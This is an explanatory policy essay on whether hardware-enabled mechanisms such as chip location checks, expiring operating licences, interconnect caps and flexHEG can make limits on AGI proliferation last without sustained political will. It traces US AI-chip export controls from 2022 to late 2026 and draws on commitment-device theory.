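# Whether technical lock-in can substitute for political will in limiting AGI proliferation

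## What it would mean for technology to replace political will

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Many researchers fear that a reckless or unlucky developer could build one that does irreversible harm. Some of them want to limit its proliferation, meaning the spread of the ability to build AGI to more states, companies or groups. Their proposals mostly work through the specialised chips on which developers train large AI models. Governments must impose a limit on chips and keep supporting it, but governments change. Building the limit into the hardware is meant to make it last after that support fades. Whether technology can replace political will in this way depends on what political will does for a limit.

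### Why chips are a point of control

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power (compute). Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm once it is published, and a finished model is just as easy to copy. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes them easier to govern than AI's other inputs.

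Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power, which makes it hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the relevant size existed in 2023. Whoever holds a chip can withhold it, most crudely by cutting its power. Inspectors can count chips, and a regulator can state a limit in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Those market figures date from 2020 to 2023, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) still describes a small number of factories that produce virtually all high-end AI chips.

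But control has to come before a dangerous model is trained. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the top open models fit in about one terabyte, so a state that deleted a dangerous model could hardly prove to its rivals that no copy survived. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) likewise treats compute as the main place to intervene, and adds that limits on training matter much less once somebody has trained the dangerous system.

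### What counts as will, and what counts as a lock

People tend to infer a lack of political will from a policy's failure, then use that lack to explain the failure. In *Defining Political Will* (2010), Post, Raile and Raile tried to avoid this circular reasoning. By their definition, political will exists when enough decision makers to carry a policy share an understanding of a problem on the formal agenda and commit to a solution they all think could work.

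For this question, political will is better defined more narrowly, as the readiness of those who hold power to accept the burdens of a limit at a given time. This definition excludes capacity, which Post and colleagues include. If capacity were part of will, a cheaper device for monitoring chips would increase political will by definition, and it would make no sense to ask whether the device could replace it.

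*Understanding change as politics not political will*, a note on the British government's website, recommends looking at inaction as a collective action problem instead of a lack of will. Two states might each be ready to stop a dangerous project if the other stopped too, yet both carry on because neither can be sure the other will stop. Technology that lets each check on the other could help them a lot, but it would do much less to restrain a government that simply wants the AGI.

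Technical lock-in means building a limit into hardware, software or infrastructure so that undoing it takes time, money or others' consent. A rough test is to ask what someone who has decided to drop the limit must still do to end it. Ending a legal limit takes only legal procedure. If a law capping training runs is repealed, chip owners can start a larger run the next day on the chips they already have. US controls on chip exports are also legal limits. A firm can abandon an industry custom, such as testing models before release, without anyone's permission. A party to a treaty may owe the others notice, but it can breach the treaty whenever it chooses, and is held back by how they might react. Under technical lock-in, those who want to drop the limit still have to redesign a chip, replace a stock of machines or obtain a foreign government's signature. Real arrangements mix these types of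 limit, and a treaty can include a technical lock.

### Three points at which a limit needs will

The first is installation, when somebody has to put the limit in place. For a meter that counts the operations a chip performs, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips carry it. The total is five and a half to eight years, longer than a US presidential term. More optimistic schedules tend to assume political will without explaining it. The estimates in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, presuppose will like that behind the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for a halt, judged that in mid-2025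 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to sign one.

Maintenance means keeping the limit in place. In October 2023 a US executive order required developers to report training runs above a compute threshold. Nobody had to get around the rule technically to end it, because a new order revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, as Ansari recounts.

A limit can also weaken even if nobody changes it. Barnett reports estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at a factor of 3, a cap fixed in FLOP would after five years permit models as capable as those that would have needed 3⁵, or 243, times as much compute when the cap was set. Somebody has to keep lowering the cap, which is difficult and unpopular, and a lock that only preserves the original number does not do this.

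Response is what the other parties do when someone breaks the limit. In a ruleset agreement, the chips themselves enforce limits that only the cryptographic signatures of several parties can change. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that no member could abandon such an agreement overnight. A state with its own chip industry could still leave gradually by going back to making unrestricted chips, but this "would give others a chance to react". They would then have to act, with sanctions or something worse, against a state that may be powerful. They would have less warning under a verification agreement, in which the parties can check each other's compliance but the hardware does not prevent a breach.

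### Binding a later self

Economists and philosophers studied this sort of problem long before anyone applied it to chips. They use the term "commitment device" for a step someone takes now to keep their later self from choosing differently.

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price, plus the forfeit, would cost him more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who sees the bet must take $16,000 or lose the sale. Giving up a freedom can therefore strengthen one's position against others. By the same logic, a state that visibly could not restart its AGI programme might give its rivals less reason to race.

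Schelling also noted that the seller can pay the third party to release the buyer. Most contractual commitments, he wrote, "shift the locus and personnel of the negotiation". A limit on AI can do the same through relocation, which here means moving the need for political will to another point, time or actor without removing it. For example, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips whose rules might be set by anyone from the owner to a quorum of states. If a quorum sets the rules, the limit depends on the quorum's political will. Relocation can still help. In Schelling's example, the bet is much harder to undo if the third party is expensive to reach or if there are many third parties.

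The best-known commitment device is the rope that ties Ulysses to the mast, so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. *Ulysses Revisited*, the opening chapter of a book by the philosopher Jon Elster, lists what people use such devices to guard against: passion, a change in their preferences, and time inconsistency (a plan that seems best in advance but not when the time comes to act). They remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay it, or keep themselves from knowing about it. The story shows that a person with good reason to distrust a later self can overrule it. But the rope works only if the rowers follow their orders and leave Ulysses tied, so the plan depends on their will instead of his.

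Ulysses has a moment of madness to fear. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a policymaker can need binding without one, even when everybody agrees on the goal and the goal never changes. Their simplest case is a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds there. But if people do build, the best thing for the government to do is to put up dams, and people who foresee the dams will build. In a model with two periods, let $\pi_2$ be the later policy, $x_1$ and $x_2$ what people do in each period, and $S$ the social objective. A government that waits until period two takes $x_1$ as given and chooses $\pi_2$ so that

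$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}=0.$$

The best plan made in advance has one more term on the left-hand side:

$$\frac{\partial x_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial x_1}\right].$$

That term is the effect of the expected policy on what people do beforehand. By period two, people have already acted, so the government reasonably drops the term, and everyone ends up worse off. The same could happen with AI. Companies that expect the government to relax a cap once enough money has been invested in oversized data centres will build them, and the government will then have a strong reason to relax the cap.

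Binding a state differs from binding a person because the state's later self is usually somebody else. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) came to doubt his own earlier use of the Ulysses story for constitutions, partly because of the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that nobody in politics tries to tie their own hands, only other people's. Elster thought this too stark but closer to the truth than his original view. A government that locks in a cap on AI binds its successors, and voters may have elected those successors precisely to lift it. Pelc (2026), in a magazine essay also titled *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The answer is fairly clear in Homer but less so for a government, which may want to lift a cap because it has given in to lobbying or because it has learned that the danger was smaller than people feared. The lock holds equally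 well in both cases.

A state also has trouble finding a constraint that it cannot later remove. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress could pass economic rules that take effect only after two years, which would make policy by impulse all but impossible. But if an ordinary statute imposed the delay, a later Congress could repeal it. The chapter on constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound* quotes Spinoza on the Persian kings, who could not repeal established laws. Presumably that worked for as long as the people around the king insisted on it. Hardware is attractive because it might constrain a state without relying on other people to keep enforcing the constraint, so each hardware proposal should be checked for people it still relies on in this way.

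### Two claims, and five years of a cap

People who say that technology can replace political will may mean either of two things. The strong claim is that a limit needs no political will once it is installed. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo, comes closest to stating this when it calls for hardware such that "no player has the technical option of unilaterally violating any such rules". That rules out only unilateral violations. The memo also provides for rule updates that several parties sign together, and those parties could presumably agree to remove the limit.

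The weak claim is that technology reduces the political will needed to impose a limit, or prolongs the effect of a brief peak of will. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) reasons along these lines. It finds too little will at present to halt frontier AI development, but recommends that governments build the capacity for a halt anyway, so that they could use it if they later decided to. Showing that a limit requires even one act of will is enough to refute the strong claim, while assessing the weak claim means asking how much technology reduces the need for will and for how long.

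As a toy example, suppose a cap on training runs is already in force, and political support for it over five years runs yes, yes, no, no, yes. The cap could be either a law that opponents can repeal in a single "no" year or a lock that takes them three consecutive "no" years to undo.

| Year | Support | Law | Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | in force | in force |
| 2 | yes | in force | in force |
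| 3 | no | repealed | in force, one hostile year |
| 4 | no | gone | in force, two hostile years |
| 5 | yes | gone unless re-enacted | in force, count back to zero |

The supporters who return in year five can pass the law again, but they may not be able to undo what happened in the gap. Barnett classes weak enforcement and the refusal of inspections as reversible, and the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. The lock is therefore valuable here, but it doesn't do what the strong claim says, because a third hostile year would have ended it too. With the lock, the cap needs support in at least one year in three instead of every year.

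If each year had an independent 40% chance of being hostile, the law would have about an 8% chance of surviving five years, and the lock about 86%. Over twenty years, the lock's chance falls to roughly 44%. These figures overstate the lock's chances because hostile years come in runs, and a single government that dislikes the cap has enough time in a four-year term to undo the lock.

The example also favors the lock in two other ways. Resetting the count to zero assumes that the friendly government of year five repairs whatever its predecessor dismantled, and that maintenance takes effort. The example also assumes that the lock was in place from the start. On the schedule Ansari cites, a country that began developing on-chip meters in year one would still be waiting for them when support collapsed in year three.

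### Pivotal acts and pivotal processes

Much of the writing on AGI risk concerns how to get through the acute risk period, when some actor could build an AI that causes an irreversible catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. A pivotal act is a single action that ends this period, usually taken by one group with a powerful aligned AI (one that reliably does what its makers intend). The glossary on LessWrong, an online forum, reserves the term for events that secure a win or drastically raise the chance of one. A pivotal process ends the acute risk period through the actions of many institutions over time. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) gives the example of states and companies that separately design, build and install the parts of a worldwide system for shutting down rogue AI.

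Political will matters to both the pivotal act and the pivotal process, because each must keep later projects from building unsafe AGI. Critch prefers the process, and Eliezer Yudkowsky has written in favour of the act, but Critch quotes and accepts Yudkowsky's point that preventing any other AGI from coming into existence takes a lot of power. If a group destroyed every AI chip in the world in one night, there would still be people who know how to make more. A coalition of institutions would have to last through elections. Either way, somebody must still be enforcing the limit three or four years later.

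## The case that chip controls fail politically first

US export controls on AI chips are the closest thing yet to a working limit on compute, and they have run for more than four years under two presidents. Such a control fails technically if it stays in force but stops working, for instance because smugglers or Chinese chipmakers get around it. It fails politically if officials relax, waive or stop enforcing it when it would still have worked. On the pessimistic view, political failure comes first, so making the controls harder to evade would do little good because officials would already have abandoned them.

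### Who pays, and who can lift the control

The argument for this view starts with the revenue that sellers lose every quarter under a chip control, which they can roughly estimate. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) summarises press reports that Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, bought more than $4 billion worth of chips from Nvidia, the dominant seller of AI chips. A rule that threatens even one customer of that size gives a seller reason to lobby hard against it. The control's benefit, a somewhat smaller chance of disaster or a somewhat longer American lead, is shared by everyone, and hardly anyone would change their vote over their own share.

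Sellers also lobby constantly, while the public pays attention only occasionally. Supporters of a control may have to defeat every proposal to relax it, because chips sold during even a temporary relaxation are hard to take back.

Opponents of chip controls also don't need to win in Congress, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 leaves the controls to the executive branch. The act lets the Commerce Department change the rules without prior notice or public comment, as the department noted in the Federal Register (2026). Officials can even loosen a control without a new rule, by granting more licences or not enforcing it. AI chips stay useful for years, and together these points suggest that somebody will relax a control while the chips it covers still matter.

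The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the benefits of the controls are diffuse. American AI developers compete with Chinese ones and gain when their rivals are short of chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay that opposes the controls, reports that the AI company Anthropic urged the White House in March 2025 to keep them strict. So there is organised pressure on both sides. The chip sellers are also not alone in wanting looser rules. The essay adds that China has retaliated with bans on critical minerals and rare earths, which hurts carmakers and other firms with no stake in AI chips.

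Officials may also loosen a control for reasons unrelated to weak political will. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive argued to the Senate Banking Committee that the United States could win by building the world's AI infrastructure on American technology while giving American buyers first access to the best chips. A president who permits more sales because he finds that argument convincing has changed his mind about what works. Loosening is better evidence for the pessimistic view when the officials' own reasons for the control still seemed to hold.

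### From the first controls to the H200

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, began requiring licences to sell the most advanced AI chips anywhere in China. The Biden administration cited national security. The Cairo Review essay traces the pressure for the controls to the national security adviser Jake Sullivan, critics of China in Congress and Washington think tanks.

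Nvidia responded by designing the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips with slower connections to other chips, which fell just under the thresholds. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the thresholds a year later to cover them, in a rule that took effect on 16 November 2023 and, according to the National Law Review, kept the China-wide licensing of 2022. Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market to fit under the new thresholds. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls on chipmaking equipment. None of this was a political failure, since Nvidia obeyed each rule and the regulators caught up. But catching up took them about a year, and they did it only because they still wanted to restrict these chips.

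The Biden administration's last big step was the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS published it on 15 January 2025, days before the administration left office. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers, to stop Chinese firms from getting restricted hardware through third countries. It also added a control on the weights of some closed AI models.

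In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes this to protests from industry and US allies, and says that the promised replacement remained largely undefined. The announcement alone ended the rule in practice, though BIS did not formally rescind it until November 2026. During those eighteen months, the rule's only effect was to leave exporters unsure which of its provisions still applied.

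Policy on the H20 changed faster. In April 2025 the same administration stopped its export to China. Developers use the H20 mainly for inference (running trained models), and according to the Cairo Review essay, the government saw inference hardware as the last chokepoint. In July, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to license H20 sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. In August, Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

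This is probably the best single case for the pessimistic view. If H20s in Chinese data centres threatened national security in April, they still did in August, and a payment to the US Treasury did not make them less useful in those data centres. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Huang had lobbied President Trump to allow some direct sales to China and to keep the controls loose. But the magnets matter too, because Beijing and a seller were both pressing for the same decision, and its timing can't show which of them had more influence.

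In December 2025 Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. Under a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026, the day it was published, BIS began deciding licence applications for these sales case by case instead of presuming it would deny them. BIS said the change was necessary to secure the benefits of US leadership in AI.

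The January rule came with real conditions. An independent US laboratory must test each shipment, the buyer must screen its remote users, and the seller must certify that exports will not delay American orders. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, so China could receive as much as a third of the two countries' combined total. If American customers had bought a million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China. On Barnett's figures, that is enough to train between 5 and 50 frontier models at the same time.

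Case-by-case review also moved the important decisions from the published rule to individual licences. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, since companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval. US law keeps licence applications largely confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether officials are being strict. BIS also kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China, so a Chinese company had a better chance of a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Singapore, even though it could rent them in Singapore without a licence.

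### Tightening in 2026

The executive can tighten controls just as abruptly. On 12 June 2026, Commerce used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the outcome as licensing in practice, even though an executive order that June had disclaimed any licensing requirement. This is not what we would expect if AI companies got the rules they lobby for. But the withdrawal lasted only 19 days, and neither starting nor ending it required a vote in Congress.

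The gap for rented chips was older than the controls. BIS concluded in a 2009 opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Megaspeed built its business on this gap, filling data centres across Southeast Asia with Nvidia chips and selling the computing power to Chinese technology companies.

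The Treasury wanted to close the gap, but Commerce did not. Axios, as relayed by Inquisitr, reported that Commerce held off for about a year even though Trump had approved action three times. Lutnick reportedly worried about trade tensions with China. In November 2026, Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after acknowledging an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Within days the government had a rule, and *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal.

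Commerce's own press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule and directing its release. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted by TechSpot, took this to mean that "Commerce resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end". Trump said he understood both sides, one of which "wants to be friendly with China".

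The official text is Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It took effect on publication, on 19 November 2026. Some early reports gave a start date 90 days later, but the 90 days are the time that data centres already serving Chinese companies have to obtain a licence, which takes them to 17 February 2027. The main terms are these:

- Anyone exporting advanced chips to a data centre, in any country, needs a licence if they know that it will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre that starts doing so later needs one too.
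- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, far fewer than a frontier training run takes.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless the chips are for a US-based company and the exporter reports them.
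- Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media, are exempt from the data-centre requirement.

This is a substantial tightening, and it went against both a powerful seller and the department in charge. But it is a licence requirement, not a ban, and BIS will review applications case by case, so its strictness will depend largely on the officials who review them. It also fits awkwardly with the January decision, which opened a path for selling hundreds of thousands of H200s to China. Ten months later the government was requiring a licence before a Chinese company could rent more than about 750 of them abroad.

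Some members of Congress want to limit this discretion. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say in AI chip exports to China and other "countries of concern", and would temporarily ban sales to them of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The MATCH Act would push US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and the Chip Security Act concerns tracking chips abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced versions of all three with bipartisan support. In July 2026, according to *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), senators included them in a package of amendments to the annual defence bill, despite significant opposition from the technology industry. By then the AI Overwatch Act's ban had shrunk from two years to 18 months.

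The progress of the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act has since depended on fights that have little to do with chips. Senate Democrats voted against opening debate on the defence bill because of its cost and the war with Iran. The House passed its own version that month by only 216 votes to 212 (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-November, Tiahrt (2026) was still urging Congress to pass a defence bill that would not harm the chip industry (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*). Neither act appears to have become law by early December 2026.

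Even so, the mood in the Senate had turned against Nvidia. Senators of both parties attacked Huang, who was by then back in his job, at the hearing on 3 December. Senator Elizabeth Warren made her version of the lobbying argument, accusing Huang of raising profits for years at the expense of national security and asking "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear on 17 December.

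### Erosion or swings

The core of the 2022 controls, the licence requirement for selling the most advanced chips to China, is still in force, so the controls do not appear to be eroding steadily. Morrison Foerster's lawyers see a long-term trend towards broader controls, "albeit in fits and starts". Most of the short-lived measures date from 2025 and 2026. The AI Diffusion Rule lasted four months, the H20 restriction three months and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models less than three weeks.

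The lobbying argument explains the H20 reversal and perhaps the year of delay over rented chips, but it doesn't explain the November rule well. It might be more accurate to say that political will for chip controls jumps after a shock and then fades as attention moves on, while the sellers keep lobbying. If Commerce grants most of the licences that existing data centres apply for by February, once the scandal is a few months old, that would support this version. If it turns most of them down, the will behind the rule was more durable than the history of the H20 would suggest.

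How much the swings matter depends on the control's purpose. US officials have mostly wanted to keep American AI ahead of Chinese AI. For that purpose, the total number of chips China gets over the years is what counts, so a strict year can partly make up for a lax one. But a limit meant to stop anyone from building unsafe AGI is only as good as its weakest period, because tightening the rules afterwards does not undo a dangerous model that has already been built.

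Chips bought during a lapse in controls also stay useful after the controls return. Suppose a control is in force for nine years out of ten, and chips stay useful for five years. Buyers who stock up during the year without controls can use those chips that year and for up to five years afterward. The control is in force 90% of the time, but chips it was meant to keep out could be in use for up to six of the ten years.

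Expectations make this worse. In Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, people build on the plain because they expect the government to protect them with dams. The situation in Southeast Asia is fairly similar. Companies that doubted the US would ever restrict rented computing power had good reason to build data centres there for Chinese customers. The owners and host governments now benefit from generous licensing and can lobby for it alongside Nvidia. Each policy reversal also gives buyers and sellers a reason to wait for the next one.

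All of this evidence comes from the United States between 2022 and 2026, with one seller far larger than the rest, which is too narrow a base to support a general law about chip controls. Most of the reversals happened under one president, who deals with that seller in person. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump telephoned Huang twice during his few days out of office. A government that needed a new statute to loosen its controls, or one with no chip companies of its own, might behave differently.

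A limit on AGI could also be harder to keep than the American chip controls, which restrict a rival, because it would have to restrict American companies as well. Anthropic has lobbied for strict controls on chips for China, but a cap on large training runs would restrict Anthropic itself and every other leading US developer. The politicians who now defend chip controls as a way to beat China would have to defend a limit that slows both countries down. Fear of AGI might win them support that rivalry with China never could, but no government has yet had to maintain a chip control for that reason.

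## The case for building the limits into the chips

American chip controls changed so often partly because officials had to keep deciding whether to grant a licence, send an inspector or close a gap. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of a chip or its enclosure that reports or restricts where or how people use the chip. Supporters hope that such mechanisms would keep working when there are few inspectors or the agency in charge has lost interest.

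Suppose an exporter may sell a thousand chips on condition that they stay in one Malaysian data centre. Without technical limits, enforcing that condition requires an official to visit, count the chips, notice that some are missing and persuade a superior to act. If the agency is short of staff, nobody visits. Chips that regularly transmit proof of their location would still supply the evidence, and chips that stop working without fresh permission would limit the damage even if nobody looked at it.

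The hardware might also reduce sellers' opposition to controls. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that a government that could see where chips end up would have less reason to restrict sales to whole countries, so a company could gain customers by accepting the mechanism. They warn that the government would probably need extreme confidence in the checks before it relaxed those restrictions.

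O'Gara and colleagues also want researchers to develop the tools now and leave later governments to decide whether to use them. They argue that new hardware takes years to reach production, so engineers who wait for a government to ask for it will be too late.

### Location checks

The simplest mechanism uses the time a signal takes to travel. A server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. The server checks the signature to confirm that this particular chip replied, and measures how long the exchange took.

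Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If the chip is at distance $d$, the signal has to cover at least $2d$ in the measured time $t$. For a round trip of 10 milliseconds,

$$d \le \frac{vt}{2} = \frac{200{,}000\ \text{km/s} \times 0.010\ \text{s}}{2} = 1{,}000\ \text{km}.$$

The chip is usually much closer than that, because cables bend and every router adds delay. If processing took 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the chip would be within 600 km. These delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so a fast reply proves that the chip is close. If the reply is slow, the owner may have moved the chip or may just have a bad connection.

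Whether 1,000 km is good enough depends on how far the server is from China. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from Hainan, the large island off China's south coast, so a chip that answers a Singapore server in 10 milliseconds is not in a data centre in mainland China. Even a signal travelling at the speed of light in a vacuum could cover at most 1,500 km each way in that time. Ruling out China is harder from Hanoi, which is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. A server there would need a reply within roughly 1.4 milliseconds, and ordinary network delays could use up most of that.

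A location check shows where a chip is but doesn't stop anyone from using a smuggled one. The maker has to protect a key inside the chip and supply the code that answers the server. O'Gara and colleagues note that some mechanisms need only a software update to security features that chips already have. That makes location checks the most mature of these mechanisms, and Nvidia already runs a commercial location tool that uses network delay.

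### Licences that expire

An operating licence is a small signed file that lets one particular chip run for a fixed period, say 90 days, or for a fixed number of operations. The chip checks the signature, counts down, and stops when the licence runs out. The owner can load the next licence without connecting the chip to the internet, so O'Gara and colleagues call this offline licensing.

Expiring licences make restriction the default when an agency does nothing. Smuggled chips keep running if the agency neglects an ordinary export control, but every chip that needs a licence eventually stops if the agency neglects to renew it. For anyone who worries about officials losing interest, this is probably the most attractive feature of the proposals.

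Chips that stop working without a renewed licence protect much less well against officials who change their minds than against neglect. An agency that has turned against the limit can quickly issue thirty-year licences. Even an understaffed agency would soon come under pressure, because a bank or hospital whose chips stopped over a late renewal would complain loudly. The easy remedy is to renew licences automatically, but that would allow neglect to loosen the limit again.

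The maker might not have to redesign the chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think it may be possible to add such a renewal requirement to existing chips through firmware, the low-level code that runs a device. Many devices accept only firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature, and some also block older versions from being reinstalled. An issuer could require evidence that the owner had followed the rules before each renewal, so that information from a reporting mechanism would help determine whether the chip was restricted.

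Firmware protection is weaker than purpose-built hardware against someone with physical access to the chip and plenty of resources. The component technologies exist, but no major maker appears to sell AI chips that need a government's regular permission to keep running.

### Limits on linking chips

The chips in a large training run have to exchange data constantly and at high speed. A cap on how many can link up at full speed would therefore restrict the largest training runs without affecting most customers, who need far fewer chips.

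O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the connections between chips so that each chip exchanges data only with approved partners. This could show which chips form a cluster, limit the cluster's size, or both. It would also help protect a model's weights from theft, so developers would have their own reason to want it.

To see how much such a cap could do, take a limit of 1,000 chips and assume that each performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second, which is roughly what an H100 manages in training. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order, would take

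$$\frac{10^{26}}{1{,}000 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^{8}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about eight years. With 100,000 chips it would take a month.

Like a cap in FLOP, this one weakens as algorithms improve. If they improve by a factor of 3 a year, Barnett's lowest figure, then after two years 1,000 chips could reach the same capability in under eleven months instead of eight years. Restoring the eight years would require lowering the cap to about 110 chips. Developers are also working on ways to train across groups of chips with slow connections between them, and any progress would weaken the cap further.

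This mechanism requires more work from the chipmaker than a location check does, because it changes how chips communicate, and AI developers use many different chips and network layouts. The mechanism is still a research proposal.

### FlexHEG

A location check or a cap on links enforces one kind of rule, but flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) would enforce whatever rules the authorised parties load. In a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, Petrie and Aarne describe two main parts. A guarantee processor monitors the AI chip's work and checks it against the rules, and a secure enclosure protects the processor and the chip from physical interference.

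Suppose the rule is that no training run may exceed $10^{26}$ FLOP. Each guarantee processor would count the operations on its own chip, and the processors would exchange their counts over encrypted links so that the owner could not pass off one run on ten thousand chips as ten thousand small runs. If the total reached the cap, the processors would halt the run. The developer would not have to show anyone its data or its model. That privacy matters most between rival states, which may not agree on an inspector to let into their AI programmes.

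For the strongest guarantees, Petrie and Aarne put the guarantee processor where data enters and leaves the AI chip, so that nobody has to rely on the chip's own reports. Replacing the chip's network card might achieve this, and an outside company could perhaps do it without the chipmaker.

The flexHEG enclosure needs stronger protection if it is meant to restrict how chips are used than if it only reports on their use. If the parties only want to check on each other, the enclosure has to show signs of tampering, so that nobody can interfere with many chips in secret. That isn't enough to secure a promise about future use, because a state could tamper openly and accept the consequences. The enclosure would then have to disable the chip permanently before an attacker got past the rules, so that a government that seized a data centre and tried to break the limit would be left with chips that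 no longer worked.

The extra cost Petrie and Aarne consider tolerable also rises with political will. They suggest that flexHEG could add 1–2% to costs in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulation requires it and 20% with high-level backing. For a $10 billion data centre, that is $100–200 million, $500 million and $2 billion.

FlexHEG is the least mature of the mechanisms. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne's list of future projects still included the tamper-evident enclosure, a trustworthy guarantee processor, an accurate record of what the chips had computed, and the software to check that record automatically. They wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, because companies may still be developing AI after 2030 in the data centres they are building now.

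The version built into the chip can't meet that date. Petrie and Aarne estimate that makers would need 1 to 4 years to add it to all leading designs, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for frontier development. That adds up to 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts serious work. If one started in January 2027, flexHEG chips would displace older ones in frontier development between autumn 2030 and late 2034. Only a retrofit or a firmware version could come much sooner, and both would probably be easier to defeat.

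### The Chip Security Act

These schedules begin when a manufacturer decides to start, and so far manufacturers have had little reason to. The Chip Security Act is the most advanced attempt in Congress to give them a reason, and it shows how much political effort even a reporting mechanism takes.

Lawmakers introduced the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025. Its original text (Rep. Huizenga's office, 2025) stated that better detection of smuggling would allow "streamlined and larger shipments" to partner countries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. In the committee's release, one supporter said the bill would "make it harder to steal from us". Supporters argued for the bill as a response to China and smuggling, and did not mention AGI.

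*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the committee's text, which would give the Commerce Department one year after the act becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" for any covered chip that a company exports or transfers abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable checks for illegal diversion, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that are feasible when the act passes.

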